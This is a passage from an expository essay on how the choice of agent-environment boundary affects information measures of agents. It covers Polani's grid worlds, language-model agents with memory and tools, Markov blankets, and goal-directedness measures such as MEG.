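The boundary also affects the guarantees that learning theory gives. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example with two equally likely situations and only one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, so the agent earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary is drawn. The agent predicts a reward of 0.5 in both situations. If an encoder outside the agent has already merged the two situations, this prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees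 an average reward of 0.5. If the merging happens inside the agent, the mean squared error is 0.25, and the theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

Jiang avoids the problem by stating the theorem's assumptions only in terms of the network's outputs, averaged over data that could really occur. These averages don't depend on where the boundary is drawn. A count of bits can't generally avoid the choice this way, because the formula for mutual information contains the variable on the other side of the boundary.

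### A body that saves bits

In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, Polani (2011) calculated how an agent's body and surroundings affect the information its controller needs. The agent moves north, east, south or west on an 11 × 11 grid until it reaches a goal.

| World | Bits per step for the shortest routes | Average steps | Average steps with no information |
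|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the top right corner | 0.166 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Goal in the centre | 1.17 | 5.5 | about 205 |
| Goal in the corner, shuffled commands | more than 1.1 | 10.1 | more than 222 |

The corner goal is a larger version of the nine squares with the charger. Again, only the cells along the top and right-hand walls contribute one bit each. They make up 20 of the 120 cells outside the goal, so the average is 0.167 bits. Even an agent that senses nothing does fairly well by choosing north or east with equal probability at every step, because the walls guide it into the corner. When the goal is at the centre, no wall leads to it, so a blind agent can only wander at random.

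In the third world, Polani shuffled the meanings of the four commands separately in each cell. "North" might move the agent west in one cell and south in the next, and these meanings stayed fixed. The shortest routes remained the same, and an observer who saw only the agent's movements couldn't tell that the commands had been shuffled. But the controller needed about seven times as many bits, because picking the right command required more information about the agent's cell.

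A body that makes each command mean the same thing everywhere therefore reduces the information the controller needs by about one bit per step. Suppose we add to the shuffled world a unit that stores what each command does in every cell and translates "north" into the right command. The agent needs 0.166 bits per step if we count the unit as part of the environment, but its commands carry more than 1.1 bits about the cell if we count the unit as part of the agent.

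Polani gave every cell equal weight. This simplification later produced wrong bit counts on the lily-pad grid, but the comparison between the original and shuffled commands is still fair because both calculations use the same weights.

### Prompts, memory and tools

A language model agent usually combines a model with a prompt, stored notes and tools such as a database. Suppose a customer asks for one of 16 equally common products. The agent looks up in a database which of four warehouses has the product. Stock moves so much that each warehouse is equally likely for every product. The agent writes a delivery order that names the product and the warehouse. The model runs once to write the database query and once to write the order, and each time it reads the whole conversation so far.

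| Inside the boundary | Bits that enter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 4 for the query, then 6 for the order | 10 |
| Model, prompt and memory | 4 from the customer, 2 from the database | 6 |
| Model, prompt, memory and database | 4 from the customer | 4 |

If the agent is only the model, the product's name enters it twice, as the cue in the file does. If the agent also includes the database, the choice of warehouse counts as randomness within the agent.

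An operator's instructions add zero bits if they are the same in every run, even if they determine everything the agent does. If the measured runs are split equally among eight operators with different instructions, the agent's actions can carry up to 3 bits about which operator it works for.

The boundary also has to specify a time span. *Agents in the Large* (2026) explains that language agents usually organise their work around one task at a time but may keep memories between tasks. A note from yesterday's task is stored information if the measurement starts this morning, but acquired information if the measurement covers both days. Whether a note falls inside the boundary also depends on the agent's design. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes a hypothetical future model that keeps its entire long-term memory in a very long prompt. Such an agent might behave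 exactly like one that keeps its notes in files, but a boundary drawn around the model and its prompt would include the notes in the prompt and exclude those in the files.

### Stored and acquired information

A robot that has learned a floor plan only has to sense where it is. Its actions depend on the plan, but I(S;A) does not measure that dependence, because the plan is the same in every state.

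An agent's policy can store much more information about the world than the agent acquires while acting. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* gives the formula n log₂ m for the information an optimal policy contains about the world, which is 50 bits for n = 25 cells and m = 4 moves. A single choice among 4 moves carries at most 2 bits about the current cell.

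The proof starts from all worlds with 25 states and 4 actions. Each world is defined by a table of transition probabilities, and every table is equally likely. There are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies.

1. In almost every world, exactly one policy is best. A tie would require an exact coincidence among the transition probabilities.
2. Each policy is best in an equal share of the worlds. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is.
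3. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves one 4²⁵th of the possibilities, which is worth log₂ 4²⁵ = 50 bits.

If the designers built in no knowledge of the world, these bits must have come from the training data. By the data processing inequality, the data carried at least 50 bits about the world. The bits count as acquired if the measurement begins with training, and as stored if it begins after training.

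The figure of 50 bits depends on prior assumptions about the world. The worlds in the proof have no geometry, so "north" can lead anywhere, and its effect in one cell gives no information about its effect in the next. The result extends to other assumptions only if swapping the names of the actions leaves those assumptions unchanged. A body whose commands always mean the same thing violates this condition. If we already know that the world is an ordinary 5 × 5 grid and only the charger's location is uncertain, the policy can provide at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits.

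The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and has no memory, and that its rewards depend only on the state. It does not cover policies that are good but not optimal.

### Agency and reference frames

The mathematics of interaction does not determine which side is the agent. In their work on plasticity, Abel and colleagues define an agent as something that turns a history into an action, and an environment as something that turns a history into an observation. Swapping the actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa.

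Several of the same researchers draw a broader conclusion. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has agency depends on choices made by whoever studies it. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal and break it down into four conditions. For each, they argue that the answer depends on a further choice:

1. **An agent has a boundary.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
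2. **An agent is the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To identify the source we need a causal model, and the same system can pass with one choice of variables and fail with another.
3. **An agent has a goal.** Some goal fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20°, and if the reward is always zero, everything is optimal. Ruling out such trivial goals takes an additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
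4. **An agent adapts to its inputs.** A fixed policy takes different actions in different states, so it adapts in one sense. In another sense it never changes, since it always responds to the same state in the same way.

Agency requires all four conditions, so they conclude that it too depends on these choices, which together make up a "reference frame".

Abel and colleagues show convincingly that a researcher has to make such choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. Some frames may predict a system's behaviour much better than others, which they mention as a possible way to choose. There may also be systems for which every reasonable frame gives the same answer. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

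We can measure a quantity that depends on a reference frame once we have chosen the frame, as we do with a train's speed.

### Boundaries based on control

Researchers have proposed several rules that would make the boundary less of a free choice. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify. A prompt or working memory that the agent can edit directly is therefore part of the agent. Under this rule, the file with the 4-bit cue would be part of the agent, and a read-only database would be part of the environment.

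The rule is easy to apply to software with explicit permissions, but control is often partial. A robot can move a cup that we wouldn't normally call part of the robot, and other people may be able to edit the agent's file. The rule also relies on the word "external". Without it, a language model's weights would be part of the environment, since the model usually can't modify them while in use. But the rule is supposed to determine what counts as external, so relying on that word makes it circular.

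### Boundaries based on causal structure

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore succeeds with probability

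0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left succeeds with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these numbers swap. A mouse that learns about the change will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

This test distinguishes pursuing an outcome from producing it by accident, but it can draw the agent's boundary too widely for someone who wants to know how many bits a finished robot uses. A trained network with fixed weights usually won't adapt when its actions have new effects, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the whole training process as the agent, not the network. A language model might pass the test without retraining, though, if its prompt explains that a tool now deletes files instead of copying them.

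The test also requires experiments that change how the world works in a way the system can learn about; changing a single outcome is not enough. The results depend on which variables the researcher includes, which is why Abel and colleagues cite this work to support their own argument.

### Boundaries based on statistical separation

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically. Once we know the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

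I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) gives the examples of a cell membrane and of the sensory receptors and muscles that surround the nervous system.

This condition is precise and can be tested in bits, but an agent with memory can violate it. Suppose the agent with the file also remembers the cue, and its screen is currently blank. The memory and the file share 4 bits, none of which appear in the agent's current inputs or outputs, so those inputs and outputs are not a Markov blanket. We can restore the separation by including everything the agent has ever read and written, but this blanket grows with every step.

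A system can also have several blankets. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that a person's blanket need not coincide with the skin and that technology can move it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lets a researcher specify the boundary or infer it from data, but the inference starts from a prior over possible blankets.

Researchers also disagree about what it means to find a blanket. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) endorses Bruineberg and colleagues' distinction between blankets as tools for analysis and as real boundaries in the world. Treating one as the other can lead to unjustified claims. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same concept in different mathematical settings. Even if that is right, the mathematics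 alone doesn't determine which of several blankets is the edge of the agent.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Mutual information does not depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. It asks how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour. For a single decision, it works as follows:

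1. For a proposed utility function U, take the policies p(a|s) proportional to e^(βU(s,a)). Each is the most random policy that reaches its level of utility.
2. Find the value of β whose policy best predicts the observed actions, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gave them.
3. Subtract the score of a uniform random guess.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also uses 0.8, which gives

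0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. So does one that always goes away from it, because the measure also allows negative values of β.

I(S;A) is also 0.28 bits for the first mouse, because it goes left and right equally often. In other cases the two measures differ:

| Behaviour | I(S;A) | MEG towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|
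| Cheese on a random side, mouse always goes to it | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese always on the right, mouse always goes right | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese on a random side, mouse follows an unrelated light | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the state includes the light, which is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse uses a full bit of information, but none of it is about the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. An optimal agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its behaviour well.

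MEG still requires someone to choose the boundary by deciding which variables are decisions and which are possible targets. If the file is part of the agent, the agent makes one decision among 16 actions, so a perfect agent scores 4 bits. If the file is part of the environment, writing to it is a second decision, and a perfect agent scores 8 bits when the utility function rewards a correct entry as well as a correct action.

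The choice of targets can make the result meaningless. If the targets include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the targets leave out what the agent is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. Like I(S;A), the score also depends on which states the agent visits.

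### Is there an objective measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or anything edible, and its behaviour in one grid may fit all three. Success can also be uninformative. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement and deliberate pursuit lead to the same result. If the utility function depends only on this result, MEG is zero. MacDermott and colleagues would interpret that as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the mouse has no goal.

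Another problem arises with two mice, because the best move for each may depend on what the other does. If the second mouse behaves in a fixed way, a researcher can treat it as part of the environment. If it adapts to the first, the calculation requires game theory and quickly becomes unmanageable.

One way to try to avoid these difficulties is to look inside the agent. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving one version feedback on a single random token per text and another feedback on every token. A classifier learned to distinguish them by their internal activity, and it also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera use sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness, so the result shows that the classifier can detect the type of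 training but not that it can detect goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that networks can pursue the same goal with very different internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. The result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used network activity instead of weights and asked a different question. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their classifiers may have caused the failure.

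They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone. They accept that such scores can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

### What a report of bits must state

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) applies the same principle to its definition of agents. Its results are comparable only if they are based on the same choices about what counts as outside, which states to distinguish and how far ahead to look. A report of information in bits needs a similar list of choices. The right-hand column gives this list for Polani's agent with the goal in the corner.

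| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Parts inside the boundary | The controller, but not the mechanism that carries out its commands |
| Time span | One step, after learning has finished |
| Memory | None |
| State and action variables | The cell; four commands that mean the same thing everywhere |
| Weight of each state | Equal for all cells |
| Randomness | Inside the controller and not part of the state |
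| Quantity | Required information, I(S;A), in bits per step |
| Reward level | Shortest routes, 10.1 steps on average |
| Method | Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with a very large β |
| Result | 0.166 bits |

For an agent that acts on images or text, others also need the exact version of the network, its prompt and tools, and the sampling temperature. If the result is an estimate, the report should give the number of independent episodes and state whether the figure is an upper bound, a lower bound or neither. For a sum over several steps, it should state whether repeated information counts once or every time it appears.

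Researchers can also record the signals at every point where someone might draw the boundary, such as the raw image, the encoder's output, each file access and each tool call. Others can then recalculate the used information for a different boundary without rerunning the agent.
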